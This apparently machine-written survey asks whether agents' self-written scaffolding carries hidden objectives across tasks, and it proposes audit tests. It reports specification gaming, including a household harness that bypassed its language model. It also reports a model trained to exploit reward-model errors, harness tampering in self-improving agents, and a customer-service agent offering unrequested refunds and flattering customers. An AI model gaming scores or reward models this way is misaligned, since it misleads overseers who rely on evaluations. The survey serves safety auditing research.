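# Do Agents' Self-Written Scaffolding Habits Carry Hidden Objectives Across Tasks?

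## Agent scaffolding and how agents write their own

Agent scaffolding is everything in an AI agent except the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training. It includes the prompts, memory, saved skills, tools and control code. Many papers call it a "harness". People used to write all of it by hand and still write much of it, but agents increasingly write their own. After a few hundred tasks, an agent may keep a log of its scores, consult notes on past mistakes and follow procedures that no engineer wrote.

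Some of these routines keep working when engineers move the agent to a different kind of task. This is useful, but it raises a safety question because unintended preferences or shortcuts might carry over too, and an inspector who looked only at the model's weights could miss them.

### What a model does alone

A large language model takes in text and produces text, and it keeps nothing between calls. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026), a survey of the field, calls it a "stateless inference engine". A model on its own can suggest a fix for a bug, but it cannot open the files, run the tests or save a record that the fix failed for a later call.

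Scaffolding puts the task and any relevant saved material into the model's prompt, reads the reply, carries out the action specified in the reply (such as running a command), feeds the result back in, and repeats until a stopping rule applies. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) counts a model as an agent when it runs inside this kind of loop with tools and memory, but not when it is called once.

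Definitions of "scaffold" vary. Anthropic uses "harness" and "scaffold" interchangeably for "the system that enables a model to act as an agent". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the prompts and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. Anthropic's broader definition is more useful for auditing because a habit can be in either part.

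A memory store is a file of notes that later runs read. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes an entry by an agent that was building programs to review research papers. The agent noted that version 55 was the most accurate but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two. The same system also wrote a performance log, a short piece of Python that records each version's score and compares the average of the last five scores with the average of the five before.

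A self-evaluation routine checks how the work is going. In Shinn, Berman and colleagues' *Reflexion* (2023), an agent doing household tasks in a text simulator stops if it has taken more than 30 actions, or if it keeps repeating one action and getting the same response. It then writes down what went wrong and starts again. (People wrote the stopping rule in that case; the agent wrote the lessons.)

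A skill is a saved procedure that the agent retrieves for later tasks. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played Minecraft and saved each program that worked, under names such as craftStoneShovel(). A workflow is the order in which the agent carries out the steps of a task. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), one coding agent changed its own workflow to make several attempts at a task and have another model pick the best.

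Scaffolding makes a large difference to what a given model can do. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) list pass rates for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks. The rates range from 58.0% to 81.8% depending on the scaffolding. They could not reproduce the top result from the published code, and the second-highest, 76.4%, came from their own scaffolding, which they developed and tested on the same 89 tasks. Without those two results, the highest pass rate is 75.3%, still about 17 points above the lowest.

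### The agent as a pair

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, write the agent as a pair (M, H). M is the executor model, the fixed-weight model that does the tasks, and H is its scaffolding. Given a task x, the pair produces a trajectory τ, the full record of model outputs, tool calls and results. A reward function r(x, τ) turns that record into a number, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score of a scaffolding on a set X of tasks is the average reward:

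S(H) = (1/|X|) × Σ r(x, τ), summed over every task x in X.

If the agent solves 12 of 20 tasks, S(H) is 0.6. The notation S(H) omits the model because the model stays the same throughout. If a new version H′ replaces H, the difference S(H′) − S(H) comes from the scaffolding, apart from random variation in the model's outputs between runs.

A note in memory has no effect until a model reads it, and two models may act on the same note differently. Behaviour therefore does not divide neatly into a part due to M and a part due to H, even though the notation separates them.

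### From saved lessons to self-rewriting agents

Reflexion and Voyager, both from 2023, kept the model's weights fixed and let the agent accumulate text. With its saved lessons, the Reflexion agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks over 12 trials. When Wang and colleagues gave Voyager's skill library to AutoGPT, an earlier general-purpose agent, AutoGPT solved three of four new Minecraft tasks at least once. It had solved none without the library. In both projects, people still wrote the code around the saved material. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had a "meta agent" write much of that code too. It wrote whole new agents as Python functions, tested them, and added each to an archive that it consulted when writing the next. The researchers wrote the meta agent themselves, and it did not change.

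The Darwin Gödel Machine removed that limit for coding. Its agents edit their own code, including their editing tools, and after 80 rounds the share of tasks they solved on a subset of SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Hyperagents extended the idea beyond coding. By then, general-purpose optimizers had begun to appear, which Lee and colleagues attribute to a jump in the ability of coding agents around early 2026. Their Meta-Harness rewrites scaffolding code, and another optimizer, SkillOpt, edits a skill document. A third, *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), raised a coding agent's score on TerminalBench-2 from 69.7 to 77.0 without changing the model. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) also trains the weights of a single model that both edits the scaffolding and solves the tasks.

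### The evolution loop

Most of the 2026 optimizers run some version of the same cycle, the evolution loop. In the standard form that Ding and colleagues give, it goes like this:

1. The executor model attempts every task in the search set, the tasks whose scores will guide the edits, using a simple starting scaffolding H₀.
2. The reward function scores each attempt. The system saves the scores along with the trajectories and the code.
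3. A proposer, the model or agent that edits the scaffolding, reads this history and writes one or more new versions.
4. The executor runs the new versions on the same search set, and their results join the history. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for a set number of rounds.
5. From all the versions tried, H₀ included, the system keeps the one with the highest search-set score. In symbols, Ĥ = argmax S(H), with S measured on the search set.

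A careful experiment also has a held-out set, tasks that play no part in the loop and serve only to test the final version.

A typical Meta-Harness run tries about 60 versions over 20 rounds. The proposer is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and in the most demanding setting it opens a median of 82 files per round. On a text-classification problem, Lee and colleagues found that the median version scored 34.6% when the proposer saw only code and scores, and 50.0% when it could also read the full execution records. The proposer therefore bases its edits on the details of particular runs as well as on overall scores. This helps it find real faults, and presumably also quirks of the search tasks.

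Some systems keep several versions instead of only the best one. When both accuracy and cost matter, Meta-Harness keeps every version that no other version beats on both. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every version that can still edit code and picks the next one to build on at random, favoring versions with high scores and few descendants.

People make the choices that frame the loop: the tasks, the reward function, the selection rule, the executor model and the number of rounds. The proposer decides which old runs to examine, what to blame for a failure, and whether to patch a line or rewrite the program. Where the border falls is a matter of design:

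- In the Darwin Gödel Machine an agent could rewrite its own code but had no access to the archive or to the rule for choosing parents.
- Hyperagents made the editing procedure itself editable, and its main experiments still kept scoring and parent selection in human hands.
- On programming tasks, Reflexion let the agent write the unit tests by which it judged its own code, so part of the evaluation belonged to the agent.

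Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving AI and place nearly all of them in a middle position, where each change is evaluated using an automatic signal and people audit the results.

"Self-written" is also a loose term, because the proposer may be the executor itself or a separate, stronger model. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote scaffolding for itself in some runs and, in others, for models as small as Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has under a billion weights. Only the scaffolding it wrote for itself is strictly self-written. The difference matters when tracing a habit to its source, because a small model may be following routines that reflect a larger model's tendencies.

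### Where a habit can be stored

A scaffolding habit is a routine that an agent adopted from experience and reuses by default. Suppose an agent always looks up its past failures before it starts a task. Its weights, saved text, or the code that manages that text could each produce much the same behaviour.

If training instilled the routine, it sits in the weights. It will then tend to show up whatever scaffolding surrounds the model, and deleting the agent's files will not remove it. (Strictly, this is a habit of the model and not of the scaffolding, but from outside the two can look alike.)

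Saved text means memories, skills and prompts. A line in the agent's notes, such as "check earlier failures first", affects the agent's behavior only if it reaches the prompt and the model acts on it. Anyone can read the line, and deleting it ends its influence unless the agent has copied the advice elsewhere. Skills count as saved text even when they contain code, because they stay in a library until something retrieves them.

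Scaffolding also includes the code that decides what the agent saves, retrieves and keeps. This code shapes behaviour without stating any advice. For example, it can fetch the failure records before every task without the model choosing to look at them. Reflexion keeps only the last three lessons in its household tasks, so it drops older lessons however good they were. Voyager retrieves the five skills whose descriptions best match the current situation, so a skill with a badly worded description may never be retrieved. People wrote both of these rules, but in a system such as Hyperagents, the agent can write similar rules for itself.

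A routine can move between these places. Ren and colleagues define a skill by how it changes the agent, and under their definition the agent may store that change as a tool, an instruction, a memory entry, control logic or new weights.

Where an agent stores a habit affects how easily an inspector can find it. Lee and colleagues argue that overfitting is easier to see in code than in weights, because brittle chains of rules and hard-coded answers are visible in the code. This argument is convincing for a single Python file, which is what Meta-Harness produces, but less so for a memory of several thousand notes, where the notes' effect may depend on which ones the code retrieves together.

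### Specification gaming

The evolution loop favours whatever raises the search-set score, which is only a proxy for what the designers want. Scoring well without doing what they want is called specification gaming, or reward hacking.

Ding and colleagues ran Meta-Harness on ALFWorld, the same text-based household simulator that Reflexion used, where a typical task is to find a tomato, cool it and put it somewhere. The executor was the tiny Qwen3.5-0.8B, and the proposer was Opus 4.8. Over the run, the scaffolding grew from 66 lines of code to 503, and its success rate on the search set reached 100%. By then it never called the executor model. Instead, it used a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of object, pattern-matching rules that parsed the task's wording, and fixed recipes that supplied the steps, such as using the fridge to cool something.

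The program completed every household task as specified, but it no longer used the language model, and the point of the exercise was to improve an agent built around one. Its recipes also depend on how this one simulator words its tasks and arranges its kitchens, so they may be of little use elsewhere. The selection rule could produce this result without any intention to cheat, because it counted successes on the search set and no version could beat 100%.

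## What counts as a hidden objective in scaffolding

Saying that scaffolding carries a hidden objective is a much stronger claim than saying it contains something odd. The household program stopped calling its language model, which its designers had not intended, but that does not give it an objective. Its table of likely places to find a tomato would do nothing in an office, so it would not push an agent toward any particular outcome there.

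It helps to separate four claims, each harder to establish than the one before it:

- A capability effect: the scaffolding lets the agent do more.
- A shortcut: a rule in the scaffolding raises the score by using a regularity that the task itself does not require.
- An implicit preference: the agent leans consistently toward one kind of outcome that nobody specified and the task does not call for.
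- A hidden objective: an implicit preference persists across tasks, and the agent serves it by different means as circumstances change, although nobody declared or intended it.

Words such as "preference" here describe patterns of behaviour and do not imply that a program or text file has feelings or desires.

### Capability effects and shortcuts

Suppose an agent's notes record that a certain program compiles only with an unusual setting, and the agent can build the program only when it has that note. This is a capability effect. To test for one, an experimenter runs the same new tasks with and without the scaffolding and checks both the agent's score and whether it achieved the task's purpose.

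Evolved scaffolding often uses more computation than the original, which makes the two hard to compare. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) isolates this effect with a procedure called "harness scaling". The agent attempts a single task, rewrites its scaffolding based on that attempt and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. Where a unit test is available, the procedure returns any attempt that passes. The gains come from repeated tries at one task, and the procedure does not aim to produce a design that the agent could reuse on the next. A fair test of what an agent has learned should therefore give the original and evolved scaffolding the same amount of computation. Ding and colleagues divide the gain from evolved scaffolding into overfitting, extra computation and a remainder, and they treat the remainder as an upper bound on improvement that would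 generalize.

The idea of a shortcut comes from research on neural networks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that "perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions, such as real-world ones. A rule in a Python file or a memory note can also be a shortcut. To find one, a tester changes a regularity the rule may rely on and keeps the task the same. For example, the tester could move the tomatoes to an unusual cupboard, or write "chill" in the instructions where the simulator normally has "cool". If the household program then fails, it was relying on the simulator's conventions.

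Held-out tasks often miss shortcuts because they usually come from the same benchmark as the search set, so a shortcut that works across the benchmark works on both. For example, if the longest option is correct in most of a benchmark's multiple-choice questions, a rule that picks the longest option will score well even on questions the proposer never saw. Ding and colleagues therefore warn that held-out tests alone cannot establish how useful an evolved scaffolding is in practice.

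### Implicit preferences

A consistent lean is a better standard for hidden objectives in scaffolding than coherent preferences in the decision-theory sense. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of values in language models, calls preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. A saved note need not produce preferences that meet these conditions, since it may bias one kind of decision and leave everything else alone.

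A tester can measure the lean with tasks on which two outcomes, A and B, earn the same reward. Let q(H) be the share of runs in which the agent produces A with scaffolding H, and q(H₀) the share with the simple starting scaffolding. The lean that H adds is then

q(H) − q(H₀).

An agent that produces A in 70 of 100 runs with H, and in 50 of 100 with H₀, leans 20 percentage points further toward A with H. The tester then lowers the reward for A. If the agent switches to B, the lean only affected its choice between equally rewarded options. If it keeps producing A and loses reward by doing so, that is much stronger evidence of a preference.

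An experiment on trained weights illustrates the second result. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Opening a chest used up a key and earned a reward, while picking up a key earned nothing. When they reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests. The extra keys were useless, and collecting them first lowered the agent's return because later rewards counted for less.

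This test means little unless the agent can observe that its habit is hurting its performance, because otherwise persistence shows only that it lacked the information. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the partner visited the spheres in the wrong order at test time, the agent kept following and kept losing reward, even though its past rewards were among its inputs.

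*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes psychological tests of motivation in which people must do more and more work for the same reward. The point at which they give up indicates how motivated they are. A tester could likewise gradually increase the work A requires and record when the lean disappears.

The outcomes an agent says it prefers may not predict what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a ranking for each model. The rankings predicted the models' choices on held-out pairs with 94.4% accuracy on average. The models then did writing tasks framed as a competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Language models judging blind preferred the entry written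 for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect extra effort, since they preferred entries written after a plain exhortation to do well over entries written without one 76.8% of the time.

This result concerns preferences in the weights and only one kind of behaviour, writing quality. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier work in which models' preferences did match the donation advice they gave. Still, the result is a good reason to test saved notes by what the agent does with them.

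### Hidden objectives

A rigid routine can pass both preference tests. An agent may keep producing A even when doing so has drawbacks, because its code runs the same steps every time, as a broken thermostat keeps heating a warm room. To have an objective, an agent must also be flexible enough to find another route to the outcome when the tester blocks the usual one.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, used this idea to check that they had given a model the objective they intended. Companies often train chatbots using a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. The experimenters used invented documents to teach a language model that reward models make 52 mistakes, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, as well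 as new ones described to it only at run time. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain this, so the experimenters concluded that the model had learned to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly.

The equivalent test for scaffolding removes a means the agent has relied on. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with positive feedback, so it offers refunds nobody asked for. Suppose a tester disables the refund tool. If the agent then just does its job, it had at most a preference for refunds. If it starts to offer vouchers, waive fees and flatter customers, it may have an objective of earning praise. The tester must run the same trial with the memory removed, because the model might offer vouchers anyway. The agent should also have another way to earn praise that it is able to use, since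 otherwise a lack of ability could look like a lack of pursuit. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* separates the two by measuring how far a model uses its abilities toward a given goal.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also makes controlled changes to an agent's environment. It combines these changes with tasks that contain several goals, and it examines the model's internal representations.

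Langosco and colleagues put the difference between a routine and a goal into mathematics. They compare two explanations of a trajectory τ. In one, the system is an "agent" that pursues some reward function R. In the other, it is a "device" that follows some fixed policy d:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible policies d

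Here η is the weight each candidate has before anyone sees the run. If p_agent is larger on average in a new environment, pursuit of a goal explains the behaviour better than a fixed routine does. Langosco and colleagues calculated these sums for a small grid world. Nobody could list all the candidates for a coding agent with thousands of notes, but the right comparison to approximate is still whether an objective predicts what the agent does after a change better than a list of its known habits does.

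Marks and colleagues call an objective hidden if the model generally does not disclose it when asked, and they trained their model to conceal it. An objective in scaffolding can be hidden without anyone concealing it, because nobody declared or intended it. Every note might be in plain English without any of them describing the combined effect. Questioning the model may not reveal the objective, since the model does not see the code that chose which notes to put in its prompt.

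Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that such tests measure anything objective. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that the tests show only how well a formal model fits a system. In one of their examples, a mouse heads for cheese in a maze. Its goal could be that piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger, and more detailed descriptions are always possible. The customer-service agent's goal is hard to identify for the same reason, because praise, high ratings and short conversations may all occur together. Blocking one route at a time rules out some candidate goals but never leaves exactly one. In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so random movement looks the same as pursuit.

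Their objection rules out inferring a single true goal from an agent's behaviour. It is weaker against the claims an auditor mostly needs, which are testable predictions such as "this agent will look for other ways to please customers if we disable refunds".

### How this differs from related failures

Goal misgeneralization is the closest established idea to a hidden objective in scaffolding. In Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment, an agent learned a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran competently to the end and often skipped the coin. The reward was correct, but getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward during training. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

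Shah and colleagues define the failure more generally, as a system that is still capable of the intended goal in the new setting but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. They do not require the system to represent that other goal internally. Most examples involve trained weights, but one of theirs changes no weights. They prompted a large language model, Gopher, with ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknown variables, and the model had to ask for their values. When an expression had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model still asked "What's 6?" before answering.

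Text in a prompt can therefore produce an unintended goal in this sense. But people wrote Gopher's examples, while an evolution loop selects text and code by their scores. A hidden objective in scaffolding can also come from a faulty reward, which would make it specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization. The hidden objective may never lower the score.

Mesa-optimization is a narrower idea than a hidden objective as defined by behaviour, because it requires an internal search. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is a learned model that does this. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because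 it does not search. Evolved scaffolding may well contain a search, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine agent's choice among several attempts, but anyone can read that search in the code.

Hubinger and colleagues also use the term "behavioral objective" for whatever a system's behaviour appears to optimize. They point out that even a bottle cap has the trivial behavioral objective of behaving like a bottle cap. So without the test with blocked means, almost any habit could count as an objective.

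In memory poisoning, an attacker plants content in the agent's memory. The refund memory involves no attacker, and Shao and colleagues list such "self-generated vulnerability" as a distinguishing feature of the problem they study. Some of their other cases are closer to poisoning, such as an agent that adopts malicious code from a public repository. The difference affects the defence because checking who wrote a note can stop an outsider's instruction, but not a note the agent wrote itself from accurate records.

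Ordinary overfitting is a gap between scores. If scaffolding H solves 90% of the search set and 60% of comparable held-out tasks, the 30-point gap means that some of the apparent improvement was specific to the search tasks. An overfitted rule may have no effect elsewhere. For example, a saved answer to one question does nothing until that question comes up again. A preference, by contrast, is a concern because it keeps affecting behaviour in new tasks, even where it no longer helps the score.

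### Three hard cases

In the Hyperagents experiments, an agent wrote a performance log with fields for the version number, domain, score and time, plus an optional field for other information. The code, which Zhang and colleagues print, has no field specifically for harm. Suppose an agent uses this logger in a medical advice service, where one version is more accurate overall but gives more dangerous advice when it is wrong. The log will record a higher score for that version, and the agent may build on it.

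The logger may not be the cause. If people supply only an accuracy score, an agent without the logger will also fail to account for harm. A useful test would give agents with and without the logger figures for both accuracy and harm. If only the agent with the logger keeps choosing the more accurate and more dangerous version, the logger has produced an implicit preference, even though its code never mentions harm. If both agents make the same choices, the logger is only a record.

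The second case is the note "Borderline guidance defaults to REJECT", which a reviewing agent in the same experiments wrote after an earlier version had accepted 94% of papers. This was a sensible correction on the original task, because the agent had to predict whether conferences had accepted each paper and its predictions had become much too lenient. The same note could become a preference if it reached an agent that screens grant applications, where rejecting a good borderline project may be the worse mistake. The test is to give the agent borderline cases in which accepting earns at least as much as rejecting. Even a strong lean toward rejection would not count as an objective unless the agent found other ways to reject applicants after someone deleted the line, for example by inventing stricter criteria.

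In the refund case, the agent's bias toward refunds is hard to locate. Each memory might be a true record of a customer who received a refund and left a good rating. No entry has to tell the agent to offer refunds, so an inspector who checked each one for false or harmful statements would find nothing wrong. The model infers the connection between refunds and good ratings when it reads several entries together, and a different model might infer that those customers had good reasons to complain.

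### Otto's notebook

Whether stored text belongs to an agent is an older question in philosophy. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers imagine two people going to the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's and looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

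"The Extended Mind" also describes Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inward but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, so he walks to the wrong street. Two agents with identical weights and different memory files are like Otto and his twin, and examining the weights alone could not explain why the agents behave differently.

Clark and Chalmers give several features that make Otto's case clear. He rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it would be relevant, he can easily reach its contents, and he automatically accepts what he reads. He also consciously endorsed the information earlier, though they are less sure that belief requires this. An agent whose code loads the same short file before every task meets the conditions about use and access quite well, and better than one whose code retrieves five notes from a library of several thousand.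 Automatic acceptance should be measured, since a model can read a note and disregard it.

Whether a text meets the past-endorsement condition depends on who wrote it. A note an agent wrote for itself roughly meets the condition, but a note a stronger proposer wrote for a small executor does not. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry if someone had tampered with his notebook, but decline to give a categorical answer.

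The analogy has an important limit, because the notebook gives Otto a belief about where the museum is, but the desire to go there is his own. Clark and Chalmers mention "extended desire" only in passing, in the case of a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals. Their argument therefore gives more direct support to the idea that stored text can hold an agent's information than to the idea that it can hold an agent's goals.

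The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini extend the idea to goals. They argue that a language agent's files contain its beliefs, desires and plans, and that the surrounding program gives these their roles by determining how the model uses them. One of their examples is Smallville, a simulated town where each character has a written backstory that includes its goals. One character, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people for their votes. Someone could have predicted much of this by reading Sam's file but not by studying only the model, so for the purpose of prediction, the objective was in the file.

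Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this is good for safety, because people can read and edit goals written in ordinary language. But their examples are goals that someone stated, so their optimism does not necessarily apply to hidden objectives, which are by definition undeclared.

The opposing view is that only a whole system can have objectives, because a file's effect depends on the model and code that use it. For example, a program could store the reverse of every instruction and flip it back before the model reads it, so anyone who inspected the file would predict the opposite behaviour. Clark and Chalmers offer some support for this view, since they treat Otto and his notebook as a single coupled system.

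For an auditor, much of this disagreement becomes a question of whether the effect holds across models. If a memory file pushes many models in the same direction, it is reasonable to say that the file carries the preference, but if the effect appears with only one model, the preference belongs to the combination of file and model. Swap tests, which rerun the same tasks with models and scaffolding exchanged, can help tell these cases apart.

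### The argument for a separate audit

The case for auditing scaffolding separately has five premises:

1. Scaffolding built in one domain works in another.
2. The score that selects the scaffolding also selects features that nobody intended.
3. Those features move with the scaffolding and change the agent's behaviour.
4. The change is consistent enough to call a preference or an objective.
5. Tests of the model alone would miss it.

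Therefore scaffolding needs its own audit.

Premise 1 would be false if scaffolding from an earlier domain did no better than a fresh start with the same amount of computation. Scaffolding that was useless in a new domain could still carry an unintended preference into it. But people have little reason to keep using scaffolding that doesn't help, so a preference is likely to spread only if the scaffolding is useful.

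To refute premise 2, an inspector could compare the versions that the evolution loop kept with those it discarded. If unintended features were equally common in both, the score would not be selecting for them, though they might still survive alongside useful edits. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) studied edits that create the appearance of improvement or break an integrity rule without making the agent more capable. They found such edits consistently in real runs, and often in the lineage of the best agent. Selection therefore does not reliably remove these edits, but the finding does not show whether they helped those agents win.

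Persistence within one run also doesn't satisfy premise 3, which requires carryover, meaning that scaffolding from earlier tasks changes the agent's behaviour on a new one. Deleting the suspect feature after the agent moves to new tasks, then running those tasks again, tests for this. If the agent behaves the same, the feature was inactive there, as a table of tomato locations would be in an office. If this were the usual result, the premise would be false.

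Premise 4 has a weaker version about preferences and a stronger one about objectives. The weaker version would fail if the lean changed direction from task to task, or vanished once it stopped earning reward. The stronger version would also fail if agents stopped whenever a tester blocked their usual method. The argument can hold without the stronger version, because a rigid preference for rejecting applicants or issuing refunds could do enough harm to justify an audit. An objective would be harder to control, since blocking one method would not end the behaviour.

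Premise 5 is false if the model shows the same preference without the scaffolding, because the preference was then in the weights and the scaffolding at most made it more visible. It would also be false if testers could predict the agent's behaviour from how the model generally responds to saved notes, without seeing the particular notes it will use.

Even if all five premises are true, the case for a separate audit also depends on showing that tests of the whole agent are not enough. Testing the model and scaffolding together, as people deploy them, might reveal the preference without anyone inspecting the files and code separately. Such tests might not be enough if, for instance, the scaffolding keeps changing afterward or people later attach it to a different model.

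## Whether self-written scaffolding works in new domains

Premise 1 is that scaffolding built in one domain works in another. The most direct test comes from Hyperagents, the system whose agents wrote the performance log and the note about borderline papers. Zhang and colleagues had agents improve themselves at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot, then moved them to grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Within 50 rounds, the transferred agents built graders that matched human experts on about 63% of solutions, while fresh agents mostly failed to build one that worked.

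### One program that rewrites itself

A hyperagent is a single Python program with two parts. The task agent does the job, such as predicting whether a conference accepted a paper. The meta agent, which is the proposer here, edits the program and can change its own code as well as the task agent's.

The starting version was deliberately minimal. Its task agent made one call to a language model and returned the reply. Its meta agent had a command line, a file editor, the location of earlier results and the number of rounds left. Its only instruction was to modify any part of the code.

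Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system keeps an archive of versions and picks parents from it at random, using these weights:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here a is the version's score, m is the average of the three best scores so far, and n is the number of working children the version has. Suppose m is 0.6. A version that scores 0.6 and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10, while a version that scores 0.5 and has none gets 0.27. The search therefore keeps returning to weaker versions with no working children, and many of the best final agents descended from such versions.

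The agents could not change the underlying models, the task data, the scoring, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues did let them rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. The average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 when parents were chosen at random throughout and 0.532 with the handwritten rule, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

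Each run lasted 100 rounds and covered both jobs. A version's chance of becoming a parent depended on its average score across the two, which favoured routines that helped with both. Median accuracy on held-out papers rose from 0.0 to 0.710, and the score for robot rewards rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The robot test already differed slightly from the practice task. The agents had practised writing rewards that taught a four-legged robot to walk, and the test asked for rewards that would make it raise its torso as high as possible. The evolved agents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, which works better than standing tall.

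### Moving the agents to Olympiad grading

To measure how good a meta agent is at improving other agents, Zhang and colleagues introduced a measure called improvement@k. They freeze the meta agent, give it a task agent A and let it produce up to k new versions:

improvement@k = (test score of the best new version) − (test score of A)

They choose the best version by its score on a separate validation set, so the test tasks don't affect the choice. If the meta agent weren't frozen, it would keep improving itself during the test, and the result would no longer measure what it brought from the earlier domains.

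The researchers transferred one agent from each of five earlier runs, choosing the one whose descendants had improved on it most rather than the one with the highest score. A child's improvement counted for 60% of its size, a grandchild's for 36%, and so on. They used only scores from the original two jobs, so the selection could not favour agents that happened to be good at mathematics.

In the new job, the agent reads a problem, a proposed solution, a reference solution and marking guidelines, and gives a grade of 0, 1, 6 or 7. Its score is the share of grades that match those of human experts. The transferred agents scored 0.0 at first, just like the starting agent. After 50 rounds, the results depended almost entirely on which part of the agent had moved:

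| Part transferred | Median improvement@50 | Lowest of five runs | Highest of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Five runs are few, but the worst result with a transferred meta agent (0.54) is far above the best result without any transfer (0.13). Nearly all the gain came from what the agents had learned about improving an agent, and what they had learned about judging papers and rewarding robots was of little use by itself.

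A comparison with the older Darwin Gödel Machine supports this reading. In that system, people write the step that decides what to improve next, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it by hand to the first two jobs. The adapted system did well on those jobs, but its agents had a median improvement@50 of 0.0 on Olympiad grading.

### What the meta agents had written

Zhang and colleagues credit two features in particular, performance tracking and persistent memory. The tracker is the score log already described, and nothing in it is specific to papers or robots except the label on each record that names the domain.

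The memory is more mixed. Three notes from one night in January 2026 show how the agent used it. The first was the note about combining versions 55 and 64. Twenty minutes later, the agent recorded that version 66 had become far too lenient and was right about only 52% of papers. It blamed the previous round's changes, which it said had "over-corrected". Three minutes after that, it saved a plan with clear criteria for rejection, a target of rejecting roughly 60% of papers, and a rule that borderline papers default to "REJECT".

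The rule about borderline papers is about reviewing, but other lessons from the same experiments are about how to write instructions for a language model on any task. For example, after telling the reviewer to be "rigorous and critical" gave unreliable results, one agent concluded that it should "use structured processes, not attitude instructions". Later versions had the reviewer list a paper's weaknesses before deciding.

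The agents also wrote code that warns when one answer dominates the predictions. In one case, a reviewer accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time. After the warning and a correction, its accuracy rose to 63%. The same check would work as well on a grader that gave every solution full marks. Other code prompted the meta agent to attempt fundamental changes when many rounds remained and to stick to safe fixes near the end.

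Such tools plausibly explain the transfer, but the evidence is qualitative. Zhang and colleagues did not remove the tracker or the memory from a transferred meta agent to see whether its advantage disappeared. A simpler habit, such as first reading the error records and fixing the output format, could account for part of the result.

### How large the advantage is

The baseline of zero makes the gain look larger than it is. The starting agent scored 0.0 because its replies were not in the required format, not because the model could not grade mathematics, so part of the 0.630 comes from correcting the format. According to the best evolved grader's instructions, about 35% of solutions deserve full marks. If that is right, a program that gave every solution the full 7 marks in the correct format would score about 0.35. A human-written grading prompt scored 0.670 on the same test, slightly more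 than the transferred agents reached in 50 rounds.

The advantage also faded in a longer experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds. Agents that started from transferred scaffolding reached a median of 0.640, and agents that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Transfer seems to have helped the agents early on without clearly improving their final performance.

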